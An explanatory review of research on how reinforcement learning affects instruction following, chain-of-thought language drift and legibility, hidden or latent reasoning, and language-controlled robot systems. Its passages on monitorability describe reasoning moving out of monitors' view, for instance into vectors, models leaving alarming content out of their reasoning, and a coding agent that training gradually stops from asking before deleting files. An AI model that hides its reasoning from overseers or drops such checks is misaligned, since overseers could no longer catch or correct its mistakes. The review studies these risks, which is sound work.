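Developers now often include instruction following in RL. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for it when building V4, and NVIDIA made it the first stage of RL for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). That model scored 83.13% on IFBench, which NVIDIA described in March 2026 as the best result to date. The score is evidence of what this training can achieve, but it may not be the current record because stronger models have come out since. It isn't comparable with scores on MathIF, which uses different instructions and adds them to mathematics problems.

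High scores can reflect practice on familiar kinds of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces IFBench to test for this, and reports that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and did worse on unfamiliar ones. IFBench includes only constraints that a program can check, such as word counts, so it leaves out instructions that are hard to check this way, such as a request for a tactful letter of condolence.

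Even among checkable instructions, reinforcement learning helps with some more than others. According to *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026), when a prompt contains several instructions, a model satisfies the easy ones more often in its first attempts, so they dominate the training signal. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model first on successful answers to the hard instructions and then to reward rare successes more.

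Rewarding instruction following can also harm other abilities. When Wei and colleagues took the model they had trained on mathematics and trained it to follow instructions, its mathematics score dropped sharply. The strongest KL penalty they tried (β = 0.12) largely preserved the model's mathematics ability but produced the smallest gains in instruction following, because the penalty discourages all changes to the model, including useful ones.

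The models still had the mathematical ability they seemed to have lost. RL on instructions had taught them to begin with the word "Answer" instead of working through the problem. When the team forced such a model to begin with a derivation, it solved more problems within 32 attempts. The reward depended on the form of the answer, so the model stopped using a skill that no longer affected its score.

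### RL for robots

RL could help robot models follow instructions, since a robot that fetches the wrong object gets no reward. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with imitation for training OpenVLA, a robot model, in a simulator. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. The other learned through RL, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for putting it in the right place.

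| Test | Success after imitation | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unfamiliar phrasing of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Two familiar objects, one requested | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Two unfamiliar objects, one requested | 29.7% | 57.8% |

The scenes used to test unfamiliar phrasing contained only one object and one plate, so a robot could succeed without reading the instruction. The result shows that unusual wording disrupts the RL model less, which is useful, but it is not strong evidence that RL improves language understanding or that the model is addressable.

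The tests with two objects are more informative. With familiar objects, the RL model grasped the requested one in 82.3% of trials and the imitation model in 79.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models were evidently using the words, and most of the RL model's advantage came from handling the object better after grasping it. With unfamiliar objects, the RL model had a larger lead in grasping, 75.0% to 65.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice had taught it to grasp in a way that depended less on the type of object.

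*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger imitation model, and RL still did clearly better in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Both studies used simulated pick-and-place tasks, and we can't tell from their results whether RL would correct the tendency to reach for an object's old position. As with recordings, the practice scenes would probably have to vary both the request and the layout.

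### What the reward leaves out

These results suggest that RL protects a model's understanding of the parts of a prompt that affect its reward, but not the rest. None of the studies set out to prove this. For example, if every answer earns the same reward whether the prompt says "be gentle" or "be blunt", training gives the model no reason to keep responding differently to the two instructions. Any difference that remains between its responses comes from earlier training.

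Wei and colleagues' experiments fit this condition in both directions, since each reward improved mainly what it measured. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also fits. Training the model to follow checkable instructions made its answers less appealing to people, and NVIDIA used later RL stages to repair this.

Other results show that abilities often survive RL even when nothing in training protects them. After RL in scenes that contained only one object, OpenVLA could still choose between two, and RL on mathematics raised the average IFEval score. RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point, so a behavior that doesn't affect the reward may last a long time.

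Training is more likely to weaken a rule if following it makes success less likely. Suppose a coding agent has been told to ask before deleting files, and it asks in half of its attempts. Asking takes time, so it completes 50% of tasks when it asks and 60% when it doesn't. If each round of training teaches the agent to match the mix of behaviour in its successful attempts, the odds that it asks fall by a sixth every round. After ten rounds it would ask only 14% of the time, even though nobody had penalised asking. Length limits create this kind of pressure, since an unfinished answer usually gets no reward, as Yang points out.

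None of these studies measured how well models follow instructions about tone or long rule documents, which are harder cases than commas and word counts. Most of a document like Claude's constitution has no bearing on any particular task, and no simple program could check whether an answer respects it. Developers can use another model to grade answers against such a document. The reward then depends on the document's content, but only as far as the grader understands it.

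## Does reinforcement learning change the language a model reasons in?

RL can make a model's chain of thought hard for people to read, and it has probably done so in some released models. But nobody has shown that a model's reasoning has to be unreadable for the model to perform well, and a model with a strange chain of thought can still understand what its users write.

In RL, a model that misunderstands the prompt, which people write, will usually give a wrong answer and earn no reward. The chain of thought, which the model writes itself, only has to lead to the right answer. Suppose the prompt is "What do three tickets cost at $9 each?" A model that takes "each" to mean "altogether" loses the reward. But if the model reasons "tix 3·9, so 27 fine", it gets the same reward as it would for writing a clear sentence.

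Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding a model for answers that look good may also change how it reasons, because the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answers. They also warn that reasoning may drift away from readable text as developers scale up RL and rely less on human data.

### Codes that agents invented

Agents that start without language can invent one if it helps them earn rewards. In 2018, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained groups of simple agents that could send one another abstract symbols. Rewards for reaching goals were enough for the agents to develop a code whose symbols combined somewhat like words (Sullivan and Koller, 2026, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*). No person took part in these exchanges, so the agents had no reason to use a code that people could read.

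Reinforcement learning (RL) can move a model's language away from ordinary human usage even when the model starts from human language. Researchers call this language drift. In 2020 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues used RL to train small language models to play games in which one agent describes an item and another has to pick it out. The models' language changed, and some words shifted in meaning. If both players come to use "dog" for cats, they can still win. A reasoning model is in a similar position to the two players because it writes a text and then relies on that text to produce its answer.

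### A mixture of English and Chinese

DeepSeek reported a milder problem in 2025. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained with RL, had "poor readability and language mixing", including switches between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek penalised the mixing, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell.

Mixing languages isn't necessarily drift. As Sullivan and Koller note, bilingual people do it too, and a reader who knows both languages may have no trouble following.

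RL can also pull reasoning towards a single language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites evidence that GRPO makes reasoning revert to a model's dominant language, so a model might reason in English about a question asked in Greek. It also cites an experiment in which rewarding a small model only for accuracy reduced its language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without lowering accuracy. The drop in performance that DeepSeek saw may therefore depend on the model and on how developers design the consistency reward. DeepSeek still rewarded consistent language when it trained V3.2, so it evidently considered any drop acceptable.

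### A mathematical definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller define drift by comparing what a model writes with what people would write. Let P(z, y | x) be the probability that human text responding to prompt x contains the reasoning z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the same probability for the model. Drift is the average KL divergence between them:

LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where the average is over prompts from the human distribution. Nobody can calculate P for all possible text, so Sullivan and Koller use this definition only in their proofs.

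This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In this order, it is large when the model hardly ever writes something that people often write, but it is much less sensitive to how often the model writes things people never would.

### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about training that rewards only a correct final answer. Theorem 1 shows that RL allows unlimited drift. They imagine a model that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. They then blend it with the starting model. As the imaginary model's share of the blend grows, the reward never falls and the drift rises without limit.

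The proof shows only what the reward permits, not what training will do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so it may never get near the imaginary one. The proof would also work if the imaginary model wrote a perfectly clear explanation instead of strange text, provided it wrote the same explanation every time.

In Theorem 2, Sullivan and Koller show that SFT, which trains a model to imitate examples, can't cause unlimited drift. They assume that every possible text has at least a tiny chance of appearing among the examples, so a model that gave ever-smaller probability to ordinary human text would eventually get worse at imitating the examples. But the limit on drift could be very high, and it depends on the examples. If a developer trained a model on examples of reasoning in a private code, the model could learn the code without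 exceeding the limit.

Theorem 3 is the most worrying because it seems to imply a tradeoff between readable reasoning and performance. Under the theorem, for any limit on drift, a higher limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want to keep improving the most capable models with RL.

### Does high reward require unreadable text?

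Theorem 3 is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because drift in this sense is not the same as unreadability. Suppose a theorem has two proofs, both in fluent English, and people choose each one half the time. If a model writes the first proof with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q, its drift is

½ log(½ / (1 − q)) + ½ log(½ / q).

This is 1.61 when q is 1% and 6.21 when q is one in a million. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, even though everything the model writes is a clear proof that a person might have written. By comparison, a model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most log 2, or 0.69.

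Reward and drift rise together in the theorem because people make mistakes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. We could build a model that picks from the same correct and incorrect solutions as people do but picks correct ones more often. If it is right with probability r, its drift is

0.6 log(0.6 / r) + 0.4 log(0.4 / (1 − r)).

| Correct answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 60%, as for people | 0 |
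| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 |
| 100% | infinite |

This model has the least drift possible for its accuracy. The drift becomes infinite only because a perfect model never writes the wrong solutions that people sometimes write. Its reasoning is as readable as that of a person who gets the question right.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but they reply with the case of a problem so hard that people nearly always fail. If a model kept writing the same reasoning as people but gave correct answers, it would be pairing mistaken reasoning with correct conclusions, so the words could no longer mean what they seem to mean. That is a real danger, but the model could instead write correct reasoning that people hardly ever produce. Such reasoning would count as drift because people rarely write it, even if it were in plain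 English and they could follow every step.

Readable reasoning may still lower a model's scores in practice, as it did for DeepSeek. To find out by how much, researchers would have to vary the reward for readability during training and compare the resulting models' scores. Sullivan and Koller plan to test Theorem 3 experimentally but have not yet done so.

### Three small models learn arithmetic

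Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model's reasoning less legible than supervised fine-tuning does. They expected this mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where RL can't just make existing solutions more frequent and the model has to find new behaviour. They suspected that new ways of writing would come with it.

The researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They chose weak models so that easy problems would be hard for them. They ran RL five times and SFT five times on each model, with different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The SFT models learned from the worked solutions that come with the problems.

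To measure legibility, they cut off a model's written reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small language models then guessed the final answer from each fragment. These readers never saw the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted as successful if it matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. In a separate test, the readers were the other four models that had been given the same kind of training from the same base model.

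The table shows the results for versions with similar accuracy. Legibility is the area between the curves for RL and SFT, and a negative number means the RL models were harder to follow.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training (first or last answer) | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after RL, best version | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after SFT, best version | 32% | 24% | 63% |
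| Legibility to other language models, RL minus SFT | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to models with the same training, RL minus SFT | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The first row counts two answers because the untrained models didn't stop after answering. They invented another question and answered that too, so the scoring program often recorded the wrong number. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma, which had to learn much more of the task, were the two models that became less legible than their SFT counterparts.

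Llama and Gemma models from different RL runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from different SFT runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer couldn't count on one model to interpret another's reasoning just because both had learned the same tasks. With Qwen, however, the RL models followed one another's reasoning more easily than the SFT models did.

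Two further checks suggest that the models relied on the reasoning they wrote. In almost all the runs, a model became more confident of its answer as it saw more of its own reasoning. It also became much less confident when the researchers replaced that reasoning with text of similar length reasoning about a different problem.

The experiment doesn't establish that RL moved any model away from human language. Sullivan and Koller compared RL with SFT but did not measure how legible the models' reasoning was before training. SFT taught models to copy neat worked solutions, so the gap may exist because SFT made reasoning clearer while RL left it much the same. With only three models, it's also hard to tell whether Qwen differed because the task was familiar or for some other reason.

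The sample texts are clumsy but readable. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The RL-trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted $30 and correctly answered $70. The wording might mislead a reader about what cost $100, a small example of words shifting in meaning, but the sentence is ordinary English. The paper acknowledges that its models didn't become as illegible as some commercial ones. It reproduces a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found by the evaluation group METR, that includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" between scraps of punctuation.

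### Illegible passages in larger models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote passages of nonsensical phrases, random words and characters from other scripts before returning to coherent prose in their final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were easier to read. Jose thinks reinforcement learning is the likely cause, since DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced such text.

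The illegible passages may have helped the models answer correctly. When Jose gave models only the legible parts of their reasoning, their accuracy fell heavily. But removing pieces from any argument can make it harder to continue, so this doesn't show that the passages were better than ordinary words. When Jose sampled many responses to the same question, the ones with more illegible text were no more or less likely to be correct. Models also wrote less legibly on harder questions, so comparing responses to different questions could easily mislead.

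One explanation is that RL often rewards a whole attempt without identifying which parts were useful. In GRPO, every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage. If a model happens to write a meaningless phrase on the way to a correct answer, training makes that phrase more likely along with the reasoning that produced the answer. Over enough attempts, the phrase should appear as often in failures as in successes, but with limited training, some phrases will appear more often in successes by chance and be reinforced. Jose describes a similar possibility, that useless text is left over from training, and a simpler one, that unstable training damaged the models.

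Training settings also seem to affect legibility. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports on smaller models that had learned from R1's outputs and were then trained on mathematics. Several settings, especially those that made the models choose words more randomly, produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens. A developer might therefore be able to avoid some illegible reasoning, without losing accuracy, by adjusting how the model samples its attempts.

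Jose's figures for R1 may also exaggerate the problem. The research note *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in Jose's experiment. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from how the original host ran R1 rather than from how DeepSeek trained it, though both companies appeared to store the model's parameters with the same precision.

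### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Readable text is of limited use if it leaves out important steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore separates legibility, whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Language drift reduces legibility. If a model works something out internally and writes down only the result, the text can be perfectly legible and still have poor coverage.

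The most capable models appear to be writing out less of their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that newer models can solve harder problems than their predecessors without writing out their reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI researchers found much the same in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the company found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

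Some researchers are deliberately replacing written reasoning with vectors. A language model normally turns its internal vector into a word, then takes that word as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods, Coconut and CODI, that skip the word and return the vector to the model:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ), eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ).

Here F is the network, x is the prompt, hₜ is the vector F produces at step t, and g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of these steps, the model starts writing its answer in words.

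A word conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000, although a model probably uses only a small part of that. The extra room appeals to engineers, but people can't read the vectors.

Both methods still depend on human language at the start. Coconut gradually replaces parts of a written chain of thought with vectors, and CODI compresses written reasoning into vectors. The prompt and the answer stay in words. But *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training does not directly specify what the vectors should be. Researchers have to test afterwards whether the vectors correspond to the steps a person would write, and further training could weaken any match.

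A looped transformer also keeps more of its reasoning internal, by passing its vectors through the same group of layers several times before producing each word. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that looped designs did well on puzzles such as Sudoku and have begun to scale to general language models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

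OpenAI used this design in part of GPT-6 Astra, and several safety researchers objected. Kahn reports that they mainly feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. According to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, he also said that computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If that is right, Astra can do somewhat more computation between words than older models, but it still has to write out long chains of reasoning.

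Looping may not be why Astra writes less. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need less text to correct them. Within OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, a model called Luna used 80% more tokens than the stronger Sol to reach similar performance, and people did not take Sol's shorter reasoning as a sign of hidden reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It tested open looped models called Ouro and found that, on most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same as the number of loops changed. However, the experiment varied the loops in existing models. A model that used many loops throughout its RL training might learn to write less.

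### What strange reasoning implies about understanding

A model can write nonsense in its reasoning and still understand its users. R1 answered difficult science questions in clear prose, which it could not have done without understanding them. Sullivan and Koller's Llama models read every arithmetic problem in ordinary English, and RL nearly tripled the number they solved. Sullivan and Koller define drift only by what a model writes in response to a prompt, so drift alone doesn't show whether a model that writes oddly has misunderstood the prompt or has understood it and expressed its reasoning unusually.

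Models also sometimes fail to control their reasoning even when they understand an instruction about it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers placed restrictions on models' chains of thought, such as telling them to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time. When similar restrictions applied to the final answer, the models complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times.

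RL with verifiable rewards reduced this control over reasoning by more than a factor of ten during training. We'd expect this if the reward depends only on the answer, not on the words that lead to it. The control seems to have weakened from lack of use, since GPT-5.2 evidently understood the rule it was breaking.

The decline isn't inevitable. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed instructions about how to reason only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one sense this makes Astra's reasoning more addressable, because a user can ask for a particular style and often get it. But OpenAI regards a high degree of this control as undesirable. A model that has it can also follow a request to leave out whatever would alarm a reader.

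Drift might still make a model misunderstand users if a word's new meaning in its reasoning carried over to prompts. The same network processes both, so a model that came to use "the cost of the dog" for the cost of grooming might begin to misread a user who asks what the dog cost. RL would correct this if the phrase often appeared in training problems and the misreading led to wrong answers. If the phrase appeared only in the model's reasoning, RL would provide no signal to correct it. Researchers could test for this by finding words whose use changed during RL, then asking the model to paraphrase and carry out instructions that contain them. None of these studies ran such a test.

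Unreadable reasoning also makes misunderstandings harder to catch. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to "clear the old accounts", meaning to settle unpaid bills, and the agent takes this to mean deleting customer records. A person or another model can stop it in time if it writes its plan in plain English, but if the plan is in a private code or exists only as vectors, the user may not notice the mistake until the records are gone.

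## If only the top layer of a system uses language, can words still govern the whole?

If only a robot's top layer uses language, words can still control which tasks the robot does and in what order. They have much less control over how it moves, because the layers below respond only to the commands they have learned. Engineers can add more commands, but the robots researchers tested in 2026 still didn't reliably follow free-form instructions about how to do a task.

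### One request, several layers

Many robots now divide the work between a planner, usually a vision-language model, and a faster controller, usually a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's current version. In one example, a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, is asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. In the full system, the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, reads the request, works out the steps, calls the VLA to carry them out and uses the cameras to check progress.

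The planner directs the VLA in sentences. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which describes the previous version, calls the VLA a tool that takes instructions in open-vocabulary natural language. Below the VLA, the system uses no language. In *CLIFT* (2026), which adapted a smaller Gemini VLA to another humanoid, the VLA sent target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a direction to face. Another network, trained with reinforcement learning, turned these into commands for every joint and kept the robot balanced. The VLA chose 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and completed that movement before choosing more, so a new instruction could take that long to have any effect.

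The company Figure stops using words one layer higher than Google does. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a top layer that reads a request such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and passes vectors to the controller, which sets new joint targets 200 times a second. The lowest layer, a small network trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement, handles balance 1,000 times a second. According to Figure's *Helix*, the original version converted the top layer's vector into the controller's input format and placed it alongside the controller's visual input. An engineer can read the sentences that pass between Google's layers, but not Figure's vectors.

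Words can still govern a system whose lowest layer doesn't use language. A person's spinal cord doesn't understand speech, but people can carry a vase gently when asked. This only works if the layers above can make the movement gentler.

### What a short command leaves out

Let r be a person's request, o what the cameras see, s the planner's command and a the movements. If the controller never receives r, then

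π(a | o, r) = Σₛ p(s | o, r) π(a | o, s).

The request affects the robot's movements only by changing which command the planner chooses. Suppose someone asks for a vase and adds "carefully, because it was my grandmother's". If the planner still sends only "pick up the vase", the added words don't change how the arm moves, however well the planner interpreted them.

A planner with 64 commands can convey at most 6 bits with each one, but ten in a row can convey up to 60, so it can do a lot by choosing and ordering commands. It could have the robot clear its path before lifting the vase, or suggest that the owner carry the vase. It can't make the arm slow down or loosen its grip unless some command does that.

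### Requests that a planner can translate

Planning can make a large difference when the controller already has the skills a request needs. Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, built a planner called Pigey around two existing skills without retraining them. One was π0.5, and the other came from TiPToP, a system that calculates grasps and collision-free paths. In the tests on a real robot, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 looked at the scene, sent one of the skills a short command such as "put the red cup on the plate", and checked the result before continuing.

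The table shows success rates for some of the 30 tasks, with five trials of each task.

| Kind of task | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | Both skills with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Conditional logic | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from errors | 10% | 0% | 90% |
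| All 30 tasks | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

Without the planner, π0.5 made almost the same movement whether someone asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup. Adding the planner let the robot act on a reason without π0.5 having to interpret it. When told that a child was coming over and asked to fill a bowl with things the child would play with, the robot first removed some glue that was already in the bowl.

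Planning explains only part of the improvement over π0.5, because the full system also had a second skill. TiPToP did well on world knowledge by itself because it already used an earlier Gemini Robotics planner to match requests to objects. Galanti and colleagues also designed the tasks to test abilities that a planner might supply. Still, π0.5's 95% on simple tasks shows that it could usually make the movements and that its main difficulty was working out what the person wanted.

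Success in nearly all these tasks depended on where the objects ended up. A robot that squeezed a doll hard and one that held it gently would get the same score, so the results don't show whether the planner could have protected the vase.

### Instructions about how to move

An instruction can tell a robot what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate," or how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end." Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested the second kind on five VLAs in a simulator. They collected failed attempts and used a Google model to analyze each one and write a correction of one or two sentences. They then reran each attempt from the same starting position with the correction, with a reversed version of it, or with no advice but a new random seed.

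| Models | No advice, new seed | Correct advice | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs (390 failures) | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The general VLAs did about equally well with good advice and its opposite, so they gained little from what the advice meant. The other two did slightly better with good advice, but either difference could be due to chance. The comparison with no advice is less fair, because the runs with advice reused the random seed that had already led to failure. Some of the advice was also wrong, as only 44 of the 50 corrections the team checked by hand fitted what had happened.

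Park and colleagues also had a planner give instructions while the robot was working. When the planner intervened only after detecting a failure, the general VLAs' average success rate barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it added an instruction at every check, their success rate fell to 56.5%.

The two planners did different jobs, so this result need not contradict Pigey's success. Pigey replaced a difficult request with short commands that π0.5 already knew how to follow. Park and colleagues' planner added advice to simple tasks that the controllers already knew. It was also a smaller model and had no second skill to fall back on. A planner helps most when it can translate a request into familiar commands, and it can't do that for "carefully" if the controller never learned a careful way to move.

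### Giving the controller more commands

Part of the problem is that a robot recording usually has one label, such as "put the carrot on the plate", for the whole attempt. Park and colleagues kept the recordings but wrote new instructions describing the movement in each part. After training on these, vision-language-action models moved in the direction a correction specified about 84% of the time, compared with 53% for the original models and 50% for chance.

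However, the retrained models did not consistently succeed at more tasks. They also did not reliably follow the harder instructions in a new benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, such as taking a described path around a transparent barrier. They had learned to respond to more words, but mostly words similar to those in their training.

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) expanded the range of commands much further. They used AI models to turn about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. Some named subtasks or simple motions, such as "move left", and others gave positions in the camera image. A planner can use a position to direct the arm to an object whose name the controller doesn't know. Chen and colleagues report that planners using these commands outperformed earlier layered systems on real robots.

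New labels can describe only what the recordings contain, so relabelling can't teach a robot to be gentle if none of the operators handled anything gently. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 may offer a partial solution, since its training prompts include how long each attempt took. A planner could prompt such a controller for a slower attempt when something is fragile, although a slower attempt isn't necessarily gentler.

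### Written rules for robots

A document of rules is harder to follow than a single request because most of its rules don't apply at any given moment, and someone has to notice when one does. Until recently, it was also unclear how a robot could use such a document at all. In 2009, roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and show that a vision-language model can now take such rules directly in its prompt.

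The Google DeepMind team used an AI model to write many of its rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, the model proposed adding a hazard, such as a chainsaw, and wrote a rule to prevent an accident, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The team then merged the rules into constitutions. It also had a model look for situations where a rule would give a bad result and amend the rule to cover them.

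To test a constitution with the ASIMOV benchmark, a vision-language model is given the constitution, a situation and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks the rules. Its answers are compared with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. The tests also included a model told to reverse good and bad but to obey its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Agreement with people, ordinary model | Agreement with people, reversed model |
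|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

With the ordinary model, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. This comparison is imperfect, because the model without a constitution was asked a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The reversed model is better evidence that the words mattered, since it had to rely on the document instead of its own judgement. But this constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, which is slow for a robot to process and tedious for anyone to check. Reading the rules literally also caused mistakes. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

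These experiments tested judgement without moving a robot. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build the full system. They did test such a check on seven dangerous driving scenarios. With some constitutions, the check caught every bad instruction, but it also did so with no constitution when the model was told to reason first and warned against tricks.

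Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used a second benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, to test whether models follow rules about a robot's own limits. Under one rule, the robot had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and lift nothing heavier. Models were shown a picture and had to point to the objects they could handle within the rules. Leading models from September 2025 and their smaller versions broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on only 200 examples, a Gemini Robotics planner broke them less often than any other model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the current planner has become considerably better at following safety instructions.

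Other benchmarks test agents' plans. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most cautious agent in SafeAgentBench refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous household tasks. In AgentSafe, whose tasks are based on Asimov's laws, many agents noticed a hazard but did not plan around it. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) goes beyond plans by running VLAs' movements in a simulator and recording whether they set off hazards built into the tasks.

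Google has also tested one rule on a moving robot. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. Stopping is the easiest rule for a planner to enforce, because the same command works whatever the robot is doing. One of Sermanet and colleagues' constitutions tells the robot to pass objects to people "safely and respectfully", which would require many small adjustments during the movement. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends using the planner to interpret the situation and low-level controllers to handle collisions and force. A rule about gentleness would then have to become a number, such as a maximum force, before it could affect the robot's hand.

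### Reasons to keep using words

Customer demand will probably keep language at the top of these systems, whatever data they are trained on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that users can redirect a robot without technical language. A robot that accepted only vectors or joint angles would be hard to sell to a household.

Using sentences to communicate between layers also makes the parts interchangeable. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can direct any lower-level VLA, and they also tested it with a person operating the robot remotely in place of the VLA. Figure's controller depends on vectors from the system's top layer, so a different planner would first have to learn to produce the same vectors.

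Developers also need words to label tasks and to write down what counts as good behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a method that Sermanet and colleagues build on, a language model criticises answers using written principles that people can read and change, and developers use the results as training data. But this keeps language in the grader, not necessarily in the controller. A controller rewarded by such a grader could learn to handle everything gently without learning the word "gently", and a user who wanted a stuck jar opened could not ask it for more force.

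### Reasons to use something else

Writing a sentence takes much longer than one update of a robot's controller. Figure's controller sets new targets every 5 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, a planner would take 200 milliseconds to write a ten-token command, enough time for 40 updates. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that their system is unsuitable for fast work because it calls a large language model at each step. Smaller models respond sooner, but Jindal and colleagues found that they were generally worse at judging danger.

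Words are also imprecise about positions, so a planner can specify a point on a handle more exactly with two coordinates than with a sentence. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a planner, Embodied-R1, that uses pointing as an interface for different robot bodies. Demonstrating a motion can also be easier than describing it, and a factory that wants the same motion all day may prefer to demonstrate it. Parada reports that Google's smaller vision-language-action model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

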